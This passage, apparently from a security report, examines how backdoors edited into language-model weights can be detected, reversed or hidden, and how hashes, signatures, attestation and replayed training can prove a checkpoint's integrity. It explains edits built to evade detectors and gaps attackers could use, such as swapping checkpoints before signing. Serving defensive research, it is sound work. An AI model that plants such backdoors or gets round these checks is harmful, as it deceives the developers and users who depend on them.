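If developers could reliably find tampering by examining the finished model, they would have much less need to protect the weight files. Testing the model's answers is not enough, since Lamerton and Roger's black-box audits found nothing unless the auditor knew whom the model served. Developers can also inspect the weights. Banerjee and Aarne think direct weight modification leaves clear traces there, so they rank it below data poisoning.

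### Crude changes and careful ones

Banerjee and Aarne give two examples of detectable tampering. Setting weights to zero leaves zeros that anyone can count, and adding random noise causes a visible jump in the model's loss, its average error in predicting text. Both examples are sound, but both are sabotage, which an attacker who wants a working backdoor would avoid.

A targeted edit need not leave zeros. ROME adds small amounts to the entries of a matrix, and Microsoft's attack writes new values into a few neurons. As for the loss, Zeng and colleagues published figures from which one can estimate the jump. They measured the KL divergence between the original model's predictions *p* and the edited model's predictions *q*, which splits into two parts:

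$$\sum p\log\frac{p}{q} = \Big(-\sum p\log q\Big) - \Big(-\sum p\log p\Big)$$

The first bracket is the edited model's loss on text that follows the original's predictions, and the second is the original's own loss on the same text. The KL divergence is therefore the rise in loss, as long as the original predicts real text well. For the refined edit of Nemotron-Terminal-8B it was 0.0022, so the probability of the correct next token typically falls by about 0.2%. One unrefined edit had a KL divergence of 2.82, which would cut that probability to about 6% of its former value and be visible in any log of the loss.

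A rise of 0.002 in the loss could easily be mistaken for normal variation during training. The loss also reflects only an edit's side effects, because ordinary test text doesn't contain the trigger. Some targeted edits do have large side effects. For example, DeepSeek's backdoor in a photo classifier lowered the classifier's accuracy by more than 20 points. Banerjee and Aarne's reasoning therefore applies to clumsy edits but not to the best ones.

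### Comparing the model with a trusted copy

An examiner who has a trusted copy from before the edit can subtract one set of weights from the other. If nobody had a legitimate reason to change the file, any difference is evidence of tampering. The difference can also show what the edit was about, as Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models*, demonstrated. ROME adds Λ(*C*⁻¹*k\**)ᵀ to a matrix, where *k\** is the key of the edited subject. Multiplying this difference by *C* cancels the *C*⁻¹ and leaves Λ*k\**ᵀ. In the earlier two-dimensional example, that gives

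$$\begin{pmatrix}1.6\\ 0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.25 & 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}4 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1.6\\ 0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

and the row vector is now (1, 1), the key of the edited subject. The examiner can then run candidate names through the model and look for one whose key points the same way. If the attacker edited several facts at once, the rank of the difference gives their number. On Llama 3 8B, the method recovered over 99% of the edited subjects, although the list of candidates always included the right ones. Sun and colleagues present this as a threat to privacy, because a developer who edits a model to erase someone's phone number may reveal it to anyone who holds both versions. An investigator could use the same calculation to read an attacker's edit.

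The comparison is much harder if the developer has fine-tuned the model since saving the trusted copy, because the difference then includes the changes from training as well as the edit. Conventional fine-tuning alters nearly every weight, so the difference no longer has a low rank, and a small edit can be hard to find among the other changes. Zeng and colleagues suggest looking at the pattern of the changes instead, because their backdoor changes a few weight vectors by a lot, while fine-tuning and compression change weights broadly.

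That pattern may be missing if the attacker trained the backdoor into a substitute checkpoint. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tested whether comparison still works then. They fine-tuned various backdoors into Qwen3.5-4B and compared each result with the original model. Their best method finds the directions in which the weights changed most and translates each direction into a ranked list of words. If a backdoor makes the model talk about whales, "whale" should come near the top. In 11 of 12 settings, a word that revealed the backdoor was among the first ten. But the researchers knew which word to look for, while a real examiner would have to notice it among many lists, some full of unrelated words.

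Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts, triggers included, but with normal answers. One of their methods, which searches for the trigger instead of the behaviour, ranked the trigger just as high in a control model as in a backdoored one. It had detected something the model learned to recognise during fine-tuning, whether or not it was harmful. An examiner without such controls could mistake innocent training for an attack. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* describes a 2026 method that needs only clean fine-tuned versions of the same original model, which a developer could produce, and no poisoned examples.

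Comparing two checkpoints can also show whether they descend from the same weights. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) describes a test for this. On small models trained for the purpose, it perfectly separated fine-tuned, pruned and quantized descendants from independently trained models. The test would expose a substitute trained from scratch, but probably not one trained from a stolen copy of the legitimate checkpoint, because the two would be related.

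*Watch the Weights* (2025) shows how much an earlier copy of a model can help in detecting a backdoor. Its method finds unusual directions in the weights and flags inputs that activate them strongly. When it used the difference between the model's weights and the original's, it detected the backdoor perfectly in all five models tested. Without subtracting the original, it was still perfect on two of them. On two others it flagged less than half of the backdoored answers, and on the last about 7%, below its false-alarm rate of nearly 10%.

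### Examining a model without an earlier copy

Without an earlier copy, the examiner has to decide what normal weights look like. The simplest approach, which the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes, is to calculate statistics for each weight matrix and look for outliers. Some of these statistics come from the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix *M* as a sum of rank-one matrices:

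$$M = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^T + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^T + \dots$$

Each *u* and *v* is a vector of length one, and the singular values σ, ordered from largest to smallest, give the size of each component. Since a ROME edit is a rank-one matrix, a strong edit may show up among the largest components.

This happens in the two-dimensional example. The original matrix had two singular values of 1, while the edited one has singular values of about 2.27 and 0.62. The larger component's row vector points in nearly the same direction as the edit's row vector, with a cosine similarity of 0.93, where 1 means the same direction. An examiner who had never seen the original could therefore make a good guess at the edit. But a real matrix has thousands of components, and many of them are large for reasons unrelated to tampering.

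Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, used this idea to undo ROME edits. They removed the largest components from the edited matrix and checked whether the model returned to its original answer. They separately trained a model to predict the edit's object, the new answer the attacker planted, from an edited matrix. The table gives results for edits from CounterFact.

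| Model | Planted answer identified | Original answer restored | Planted answer still given |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 99.4% | 94.5% | 1.3% |
| GPT-J | 97.6% | 80.0% | 2.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 96.5% | 80.0% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.2% | 62.9% | 26.1% |

The last two columns show the best result for each model. An examiner wouldn't know in advance how many components to remove, but this doesn't matter much. Removing 11 from every model would have restored between 62.6% and 94.5% of the original answers.

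Reversal worked less well on the newer models, probably because the edit stands out less. The largest component had a similarity of 0.98 to the edit on GPT2-XL, but only 0.20 on Llama 3, where the edit was spread over several components. Removing those components did no visible harm on six benchmarks, but Youssef and colleagues compared the repaired Llama 3 with the edited version, not with the original.

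To reach the high rates for identifying the planted answer, the examiner has to know which matrix the attacker edited and which editing method they used. For training, the experimenters also made 600 practice edits to the clean model, and an examiner with no earlier copy has no clean model to edit.

Both experiments also assume that somebody has edited the model. To detect edits, Youssef and colleagues removed between 0 and 15 components and counted how many different continuations the model gave for the same text. The average was 2.46 for edited versions of GPT-J and 1.37 for the clean model. The gap was smaller on Llama 3, where the averages were 1.84 and 1.36. They did not turn these averages into detection and false-alarm rates, which an examiner would need.

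### Microsoft's detector

Zeng and colleagues report such rates in the full paper, so Kevin Kirkwood's complaint that Microsoft gave none doesn't apply to it. They collected 114 checkpoints with their own backdoor and 103 unedited public ones, and tried two ways of telling them apart without a clean reference copy.

In one test, a language model had up to two hours to inspect each checkpoint and could run it. GPT-6 Astra correctly called 72.8% of the edited checkpoints edited and called only one clean checkpoint edited, but it never called a checkpoint clean. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly called 93.2% of the clean checkpoints clean, but it also called 41.2% of the edited ones clean.

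The other was a statistical detector that always gives the same result for the same checkpoint. It scores each checkpoint on five features of the neurons in the last feed-forward block, such as whether any neuron has unusually large or small weights and whether its output points towards one particular token. The experimenters fitted the detector to 151 checkpoints and tested it on the remaining 66, where it flagged 91.4% of the edited checkpoints and 9.7% of the clean ones.

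These percentages come from 32 of 35 edited checkpoints and 3 of 31 clean ones. With so few clean checkpoints, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 26%. The edited checkpoints were all variants of three models, and the random split put close relatives of the test checkpoints into the training set, so the detector might do worse on a model with no relatives there. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they tested it only on their own kind of edit.

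Even if the rates are exactly right, a warning from this detector means little when tampering is rare. Suppose that one checkpoint in 1,000 has been edited. Then

$$P(\text{edited} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{0.001 \times 0.914}{0.001 \times 0.914 + 0.999 \times 0.097} \approx 0.9\%$$

If 100 of 100,000 checkpoints were edited, the detector would flag 91 of them and about 9,690 of the 99,900 clean ones, so fewer than 1% of its warnings would be correct. For half to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09%, roughly a hundredth of the measured rate. Confirming a rate that low would require testing the detector on thousands of clean checkpoints.

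False alarms are a serious problem for a site as open as Hugging Face. But a developer that checks 50 of its own checkpoints would get about five false alarms and could investigate each one, for example by comparing the file with a trusted copy. Missed edits matter more for the developer. Researchers have designed some edits to evade particular detectors, so a clean result is weak evidence against kinds of edit the detector was not built to find.

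### Backdoors that no practical test can find

A better detector might seem to be only a matter of time. But Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that for some models no efficient detector can exist, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. Let *h* be a model from honest training and *h̃* a backdoored one. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every test *D* that runs in a reasonable time, the difference

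$$\big|\Pr[D(\tilde{h}) = 1] - \Pr[D(h) = 1]\big|$$

is negligibly small. In other words, no practical test flags backdoored models noticeably more often than honest ones.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved this separately for examiners who can only query the model and for examiners who can read its weights. The result for queries applies to any classifier. The attacker adds a component that overrides the model's answer when the input contains a valid digital signature. Only the holder of a secret key can produce such a signature, so a tester could try inputs for years without finding one that makes the model misbehave. The proof assumes the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Most modern cryptography depends on the same assumption. However, the construction does not hide the extra component from someone who reads the weights.

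Hiding a backdoor from that examiner is much harder, and Goldwasser and colleagues managed it only for two simple kinds of network. Each has a single hidden layer, whose weights the developer draws at random and never changes. The attacker draws them from a different distribution, so that they look random but contain a secret pattern. Adding the secret to any input then changes the model's answer. For one kind of network, noticing the pattern would require solving lattice problems, the basis of codes meant to resist quantum computers. For the other, it would require solving sparse PCA, the problem of finding a faint signal that affects only a few coordinates of very noisy data.

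In these two constructions, the attacker uses the prescribed training data and algorithm and tampers only with the random numbers. Checking an accurate log of the data would not reveal the backdoor. Locking the finished checkpoint would not help either, because the backdoor is already in it.

We can conclude much less about language models from the theorem. The proof for examiners who can read the weights requires a random layer that training leaves unchanged, but training a language model changes all of its many layers. The theorem also shows only that some backdoors are undetectable, and Microsoft's edit clearly isn't one of them. There is even some doubt about how useful the original backdoors were, because *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) points out that in the lattice-based version, someone without the secret can find inputs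 that fool the model more effectively than the backdoor does.

Later papers extend the result, but each has limitations. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) covers language models, but it assumes that even honest developers scramble their models with indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic technique that hides how a program works and is still far too slow for practical use. Bogdanov and colleagues cover deep networks and prove that backdoored weights are nearly indistinguishable from honestly trained ones, even with unlimited computing power, but the first layer still has to be random and frozen. Their backdoor is also narrower than usual, in that it lets the attacker find very different inputs that produce nearly the same output.

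Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, come closest to a realistic attack. They add backdoors to image classifiers that others have already trained, and the attack succeeds more than 93% of the time on a standard set of photographs. They prove that no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored model from a copy of the original with random noise added. An examiner who had kept the original weights could still see at once that they had changed, but might not be able to tell whether the change was more than noise.

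Theory also bears on the ranking that puts data poisoning above weight edits. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who can influence a model only through the labels on poisoned examples. Such an attacker can install a rule for what counts as a trigger only if the model can learn it from those examples, and a defender with as many labelled examples can then learn the rule in the same way. An attacker who writes directly to the weights avoids this limit, because the rule doesn't have to be learnable. But the defender needs examples of the trigger, and a developer who doesn't suspect a backdoor has none.

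So Banerjee and Aarne's ranking seems wrong for skilled attackers if detectability is the only criterion. It may still be right overall, because poisoning doesn't require access to the developer's storage.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Even if some backdoors are impossible to find, a developer might try to remove them. The 2022 theorem's co-author Or Zamir compared this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues proved in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) that removing backdoors without finding them can work in certain cases.

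They illustrate the idea with a program that adds and subtracts numbers modulo *n* but gives wrong answers to 15% of questions. To find *x* + *y*, the user picks a random number *u*, asks the program for *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and then asks it to add the two results. With *n* = 10, *x* = 7, *y* = 5 and *u* = 4, the program should answer 1 to each of the first two questions and 2 to the third, which is 7 + 5 modulo 10. Because the user asks these randomized questions instead of the original one, it doesn't matter if an attacker has rigged the original answer. Each of the three answers has a 15% chance of being wrong, so the chance of any error is at most 45%, and all three are correct at least 55% of the time. Repeating the procedure many times with new random numbers and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely.

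The method works only for tasks where the answers to random questions can be combined into the answer to the real one. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues proved their results for tasks whose correct answers are close to a linear or polynomial function, or to a function from a class that includes shallow decision trees. Nobody knows how to break a request such as "fix the bug in this program" into random requests this way.

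The 2022 paper also suggests adding random noise to the input several times and averaging the model's answers. This defence works if the noise is larger than the change that activates the backdoor, but an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can design the backdoor to require a larger change. Further training is not dependable either. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an attacker can convert any neural network into one of similar size that gives the same answers and that gradient descent doesn't change at all. They left open whether the backdoors hidden from examiners who can read the weights could also survive further training.

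For language models, the available methods have no such proofs. A developer could remove the largest components from the model's matrices as a precaution, but more than a quarter of the planted answers in Qwen2.5-7B survived this. Huang and colleagues' method of training in a second backdoor usually works. A developer who still has an unaltered copy of the weights can restore it instead.

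## What do hashes and signatures prove about a checkpoint?

A developer who wants to restore an unaltered copy of a model can use a cryptographic hash to identify one. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, which is 32 bytes long for the widely used SHA-256. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file with that hash. If the developer records the hash when training finishes, they can later compare it with the hash of the stored file to check whether even one bit has changed.

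A hash check detects a one-bit edit to a checkpoint as reliably as the replacement of every weight. Either change alters about half of the hash's 256 bits, and the program only tests whether two hashes are equal. Microsoft's seven-neuron backdoor would therefore be as easy to detect as a completely different model. The chance that an altered file happens to have the right hash is about 1 in 2²⁵⁶. But a mismatch doesn't show what changed, and even a harmless edit to a text label inside the file causes one.

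### From many files to one signature

SHA-256 works through a file from start to end, because each step needs the result of the one before, and this is slow for a large model. A Merkle tree gets around the problem. The program cuts the data into blocks, hashes each block separately, and then hashes the results in pairs until a single root hash remains. For four blocks with hashes *h*₁ to *h*₄, the root is

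$$r = H\big(H(h_1 \,\|\, h_2)\ \|\ H(h_3 \,\|\, h_4)\big)$$

where ‖ means joining two hashes end to end. Gan and Ghodsi (2025), in *Sentry*, used blocks of 8,192 bytes. At that size, the 1,863 GiB checkpoint described earlier would have about 244 million blocks and a tree 28 levels high. Thousands of processor cores can hash the blocks at the same time, and a change to any block changes the root.

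Since a checkpoint usually consists of many files, the developer also needs a manifest, which lists every file with its hash. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends signing the whole manifest once instead of signing each file separately. With separate signatures, an attacker could mix shards from two approved checkpoints, and every signature would still be valid. The loading program should also reject files that the manifest doesn't list, or an attacker could add an adapter without changing the original weights.

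The signature is necessary because an attacker who can overwrite the weights may also be able to overwrite the manifest. The developer uses a private key to compute the signature from the manifest, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. Without the private key, an attacker can write a new manifest but can't produce a valid signature for it.

The developer can then publish the signature in a transparency log, which accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone alter old ones. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how Sigstore, a free signing service for software, does this for models. The training program proves its identity and receives a certificate that is valid just long enough to sign one model, and the log stores both the certificate and the signature. If a rogue insider signs a model in the company's name, the log makes the signature visible, but somebody at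 the company has to notice the unexpected entry. The log therefore can't stop such a release by itself, although Sigstore presents it as a way to do so.

Finally, the program that loads the checkpoint verifies the signature, hashes the files again and compares each hash with the manifest. CoSAI advises doing this as late as possible, ideally just before the weights go from disk into memory, to shorten the time between check and use. Spoczynski and Melara (2025) point out in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* that an attacker may still be able to alter the weights after the main processor checks them and before a graphics processor (GPU) uses them. Gan and Ghodsi's system avoids this by hashing the weights after they reach the GPU's memory.

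### Checking every new set of weights

Developers can also use hashes during training. In *INTELLECT-2*, Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-weight model by reinforcement learning. Volunteers' computers around the world generated answers, which central machines used to update the weights. Relay servers sent out the new weights in pieces. Each volunteer's machine reassembled the pieces, computed their SHA-256 hash and compared it with a reference hash from the training machines. If the hashes differed, the volunteer's machine discarded the checkpoint and tried the next one, because the old one would probably be out of date before a second download finished.

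Banerjee and Aarne worried that weights in training have no stable hash to compare against. INTELLECT-2 shows that a developer can solve this by issuing a new reference hash with each set of weights it distributes. However, its check mainly guarded against faulty downloads. The reference hash travelled through the same relay servers as the weights, and Jaghouar and colleagues treated those servers as trusted. Someone who controlled a relay could have replaced both the weights and the hash, unless the training machines had also signed the hash.

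### A chain of three records

A matching hash shows that one checkpoint hasn't changed since someone recorded its hash. To cover a whole training process, the developer needs a provenance record for each stage, linked to the record before it. Suppose a model goes through midtraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. At the end of each stage, the training system signs the hashes of the checkpoint it loaded, the data, the code and the checkpoint it saved. The table uses made-up hashes, shortened to two characters.

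| Stage | Input checkpoint | Data | Code | Output checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Midtraining | 19 | a4 | 70 | 5c |
| 2. Fine-tuning | 5c | b8 | 71 | e2 |
| 3. Reinforcement learning | e2 | d1 | 72 | 3f |

To verify the chain, an auditor checks the three signatures, confirms that each stage's input matches the previous stage's output, and confirms that the finished model's hash is 3f.

Suppose an attacker replaces the fine-tuned checkpoint after stage 2 has signed its record, and the replacement's hash is 96. Stage 3 loads the file and computes 96, but stage 2's record lists e2. A well-designed program stops there. If it continues, its record will list 96 as the input, and the auditor will see that the two records don't match. Detection depends on stage 3 hashing the file it loads. If it just copies e2 from the previous record, the records will match even though training started from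 the attacker's weights.

Suppose the attacker instead replaces the file after fine-tuning ends but before the system hashes and signs the output. The record for stage 2 will then list 5c, b8, 71 and 96, and stage 3 will load a file with the hash 96, as expected. All the signatures will be valid and all the hashes will match, but the listed data and code did not produce checkpoint 96. Hashes can identify a stage's inputs and outputs, but showing that the inputs produced the outputs takes separate evidence about the training.

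Signing sooner makes this attack harder. CoSAI recommends signing a model as soon as it exists, as well as at publication, because an insider could tamper with it in between. Gan and Ghodsi's system can sign a checkpoint while it is still in GPU memory, before it reaches storage. Signing in memory wouldn't stop an attacker who controls the training program, since that program could alter the weights before signing.

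An attacker can also replace the checkpoint that training reloads after a crash. A record that covers only the start and end of a stage would miss the replacement, and the system would finish training from the attacker's weights and sign the result. To prevent this, the system has to sign every checkpoint it might reload, including the optimizer state, and verify the signature at each restart.

### Current tools and who uses them

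Google (2023) proposed protecting machine-learning models with two existing tools for software, Sigstore and SLSA. SLSA is a set of rules for building software so that others can verify it. It relies on in-toto, a format in which each party signs a record of the step it carried out. The chain of three records above could use this format, though SLSA does not specify what a record of model training must contain.

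Tools for signing finished models are further along. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first stable version of a signing tool from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) in April 2025. A standard format, OpenSSF Model Signing, followed two months later. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes how the format covers weights, configuration files and datasets with one signature. It works with Sigstore or with a company's own keys, so a developer that wants to keep its checkpoints secret doesn't need a public log.

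NVIDIA signs every model in its NGC catalogue with this standard. However, NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* explains that the company's software automatically checks only the files' checksums. To verify the signature, a customer has to install a separate tool and download the signature and certificate. IBM also signs its Granite models, but its *Signature verification* calls the feature experimental. Google's model-sharing site Kaggle has tested a system that automatically signs models when users upload them, according to OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025).

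Automatic signing ties a model to the account that uploaded it, which helps only users who know which account to expect. PoisonGPT would have had a valid signature from "EleuterAI", and a user who overlooked the missing letter in the name could have overlooked it in the signature too. These examples also concern published models rather than the checkpoints that move between training stages inside a company.

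Optional checks are easy to skip, and delegating the work to an AI agent may not help. *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?* (2026) audited six AI models installing software packages and found no case of an assistant running a verification command. The most expensive hosted model cost 70 times as much as the cheapest and did no better. The audit covered ordinary software, not model weights, but it supports making verification a fixed part of the loading program.

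*AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype platform that creates provenance records during training. Users submit a dataset, a base model and settings, and the platform runs the training itself. It then hashes these inputs and the resulting model, and signs the record. Creating a record took about 0.4 seconds, whether training had lasted 13 seconds or almost four minutes.

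The platform can certify the process because users can't run their own code on it. Frontier developers would find this restriction hard to accept, since their researchers change training code all the time. The prototype also supports only simple TensorFlow models for tables and images, signs everything with one key, and covers one training step at a time. Linking the records into a chain like the one above remains future work.

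### The cost of checking large models

Gan and Ghodsi measured how long it takes to hash GPT-2 XL. A CPU took up to 26 seconds, compared with 34 seconds to save the model. With their fastest method, a GPU was between 11 and 269 times as fast, depending on the model and the hash function. Signing the result took about 9 milliseconds.

Spoczynski and Melara estimate that hashing a 100-gigabyte model takes several minutes on an ordinary processor and seconds on a GPU. Elsewhere they estimate 50 to 100 hours for 10,000 models of 50 gigabytes each, or only about a minute per 100 gigabytes, so these figures are rough. At three minutes per 100 gigabytes, one processor would need an hour for the 1,863 GiB checkpoint. But a manifest has a separate hash for each file, so a hundred machines could share the work and finish in under a minute, if storage can deliver the files that fast. That time is negligible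 for a training run that lasts weeks, but it matters more for a service that constantly starts new servers, each of which has to check its own copy.

### Compressed and merged models

A compressed checkpoint needs a new hash and a new signature. The new signature shows who published the file, but not that the file came from the approved original. Someone could add a backdoor while compressing the model and sign the result.

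To rule this out, another party has to repeat the compression and get exactly the same file. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, checked whether the information published with the most popular compressed models on Hugging Face was enough to do this. None of the 198 repositories they examined recorded everything their procedure required, and all of them omitted how the compression program had been built.

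This detail matters because some processors calculate *a* × *b* + *c* in one step and others in two, which can round the result slightly differently. In most of the formats that Liu and Tsai tested, the program searches for the best scale for each block of weights, and a tiny difference can make it choose another scale, which changes the stored numbers. Default versions of the program on two types of processor produced different files in three of four formats. Turning off the one-step calculation made the files identical in all four, with no measurable loss of quality in the model they tested.

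Liu and Tsai then tried to reproduce eight compressed Qwen files from their published descriptions and succeeded with only one. After they added the rounding setting and the precision used for each matrix, seven of the eight matched exactly on a standard PC processor. The compression program also used statistics about which weights matter most. Recomputing these statistics gave slightly different values, so a developer has to keep and hash the originals.

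Accepting a checkpoint that only roughly matches the original would leave room for tampering. In a model with 1.5 billion weights, Liu and Tsai found that about two million small, randomly placed changes could pass as ordinary rounding differences. More worryingly, they slightly changed the numbers for a single word and made the model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". All three of their statistical tests missed this edit, but an exact comparison of hashes would have caught it.

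A developer compressing its own model is in a better position than these outsiders, because it can record every setting and have a second machine repeat the work. The same applies to merging if the record lists the proportions used and the hash of each checkpoint merged. But repeating the work only shows that the developer followed the recorded procedure. An attacker can prepare weights that behave normally until someone compresses them, and following the procedure correctly will then produce a compromised model.

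### Checking the model that answers users

A server may load the approved file and still run something else, or an operator may load a different file. Hardware attestation is meant to expose both. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a part of the computer that the hardware isolates from everything else, including the machine's administrators. The hardware hashes the software inside and signs the result with a key built into the chip.

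For a language model, the hardware measures the program that runs the model, and that program hashes the weights. *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes a version in which the program's code is public but the weights stay secret. An auditor reads the code, confirms from the hardware's signature that the server is running it, and can then trust the hash it reports for the weights. An administrator who swapped the weights would change the reported hash, and altering the program to report a false hash would change the hardware's measurement.

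A hash describes the weights only at the time it was computed. The system in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) hashes the weights once at startup and reuses the result for every later answer, since hashing them each time would be too slow. If somebody altered the weights in memory afterwards, the system would keep reporting the old hash. The hardware's isolation is supposed to prevent such changes, so the hash is reliable evidence about later answers only if that isolation holds.

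Attestation also requires trust in the chip maker. According to *FlashProve-Next* (2026), the manufacturer's keys must be safe, its firmware sound, and the chip resistant to side channels, which leak secrets through signals such as timing or power use. Vandendriessche and colleagues note that researchers have found side-channel flaws in Intel's trusted environments. An attacker who extracted an attestation key could sign false reports about any model. Attestation also needs particular GPUs and doesn't cover some other AI chips, such as Google's TPUs.

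Another approach is to check the computation itself. In INTELLECT-2, the volunteers' machines sent a compact fingerprint of the model's internal states along with each answer. A trusted machine with its own copy of the weights recomputed the states, up to 100 times faster than the original generation, and compared them. Producing the fingerprints slowed generation by about 1%. An outside customer can't run this check without the weights, but a developer can run it on its own servers.

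Jaghouar and colleagues report that the method reliably detects compressed or malicious versions of a model. But it has to tolerate small differences between GPUs, and a backdoor like Microsoft's barely affects the model's predictions on ordinary text, so the check might miss the backdoor unless an answer happened to involve the trigger. Cryptographic proofs can convince a customer without revealing the weights, but *FlashProve-Next* reports that creating one takes roughly 71 to 93 times as long as a normal server needs to read the prompt, even in the most efficient system its authors know of.

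### What a valid signature leaves open

A signature shows that someone with the right key approved a file. CoSAI says a signature does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. If a developer unknowingly trains a model on poisoned data and signs it, the signature will protect the poisoned model from later changes.

The signature on an old checkpoint also stays valid, so it would not stop anyone from restoring that checkpoint. To prevent this, the loading program has to require the hash approved for the current job rather than accept any valid signature from the company.

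Signing the weights also does not protect the files distributed with them. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through the templates that format a model's input. Developers often leave these templates out of the signature. Signing the entire release and verifying it whenever the model runs would prevent the attack, but this is rare on open model-sharing sites.

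An attacker who steals the developer's signing key can sign an altered checkpoint, and the signature will be as valid as the developer's own. Sigstore's short-lived certificates leave no long-term key to steal, but an attacker who takes over the training program's account can request a certificate in its name. A dishonest employee authorized to sign checkpoints can sign an altered one without stealing anything. A transparency log would show which account signed the compromised checkpoint and when, but the entry would look normal, so the log would help only once someone had a reason to suspect the model.

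## How can a checkpoint be tied to the training said to have produced it?

Signed records don't help if an attacker replaces a checkpoint before anyone has hashed it. Training changes the weights at every step, so there is no reference hash in advance to compare the checkpoint against. Someone has to show instead that training with the declared data and code produces each checkpoint from the previous one.

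The simplest check is to repeat a training step from the same starting point and compare the results. Repeating every step would take as much computation as the original training, so researchers have looked for ways to repeat only a sample of the steps or to use a cryptographic proof instead.

### Repeating part of the training

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed the first version of the sampling approach. The trainer keeps a log of checkpoints, the batches used between them, and the training settings. A verifier picks some intervals from the log, loads the checkpoint at the start of each, repeats the training, and compares the result with the checkpoint at the end. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) puts the condition compactly. For every interval *i* in a valid log,

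$$\operatorname{dist}\big(w_{i+1},\ g(w_i, x_i)\big) \le \varepsilon$$

where *x* is the data, *g* is the training procedure, dist is a measure of how far apart two sets of weights are, and ε is a tolerance for small numerical differences.

Jia and colleagues meant their method to settle disputes over who owns a model and to check work done by untrusted machines. They wanted to stop people from claiming credit for training they hadn't done. They argued that working backwards from a finished model to a plausible log takes at least as much computation as training. This gives little protection against an insider planting a backdoor, who may be willing to do all the honest training as long as the verifier also accepts a few dishonest steps.

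The original security argument also failed. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) reports that later researchers constructed logs that passed the check with less computation than honest training. The tolerance is part of the problem. The verifier starts each interval from a logged checkpoint, so an error just under ε in one interval isn't carried into the next check, and over *T* intervals the weights could drift by as much as *T*ε. A seven-neuron edit would also barely change a distance calculated over billions of weights. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) therefore requires the replay to match exactly.

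Storage is another difficulty. The 1,863 GiB checkpoint described earlier is about 2 terabytes, so saving one every 100 steps in an 80,000-step run would take 1.6 petabytes.

### Why two honest machines disagree

Reproducing a checkpoint exactly by rerunning its training is difficult because computers round their results, and the order of the calculation affects the rounding. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and adding 1,000 gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A GPU splits a long sum among thousands of parallel units and combines the parts in an order that depends on the chip. Two machines can therefore run the same training step correctly and get slightly different weights, and the differences grow as training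 continues.

*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) lists other causes. Some chips combine multiplication and addition in one step, which also made it harder to reproduce compressed models. Some treat numbers very close to zero as exactly zero. Different chips generate different random numbers from the same starting value, and ordinary data-loading programs change the order of the batches when the number of GPUs changes.

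Donaghy and colleagues distinguish determinism from reproducibility. A deterministic program gives the same result every time on the same machine with the same software, while a reproducible one gives bit-for-bit identical results on different hardware. Common training software can be made deterministic with the right settings, but *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) notes that such software generally doesn't guarantee identical results across chip types or software versions.

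A developer with a spare set of identical machines can check a checkpoint by replaying its training, as long as the calculations are deterministic. Xia and colleagues fine-tuned models of 7 to 14 billion weights using LoRA and deterministic settings, then replayed 2,100 steps on matching hardware, and every step matched to the last bit. On the 7-billion-weight model, recording and deterministic calculation together slowed training by 13% to 50%, with the largest slowdown on the longest texts.

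Making training reproducible adds much more computing time. Donaghy and colleagues, at the company Gensyn, wrote their own versions of the basic operations, which always calculate in the same order. They used them to pre-train Open-1B, a model with 1.61 billion weights, on 400 billion tokens, and published the data, the code and a checkpoint for every 100 steps. Anyone can replay any of the 80,957 steps on one consumer machine, including an Apple laptop, and compare the result with a published hash. Training took almost a month on 48 GPUs. Ordinary software would have been about five times as fast, or nearly seven times as fast counting the time the system spent computing a hash after every step.

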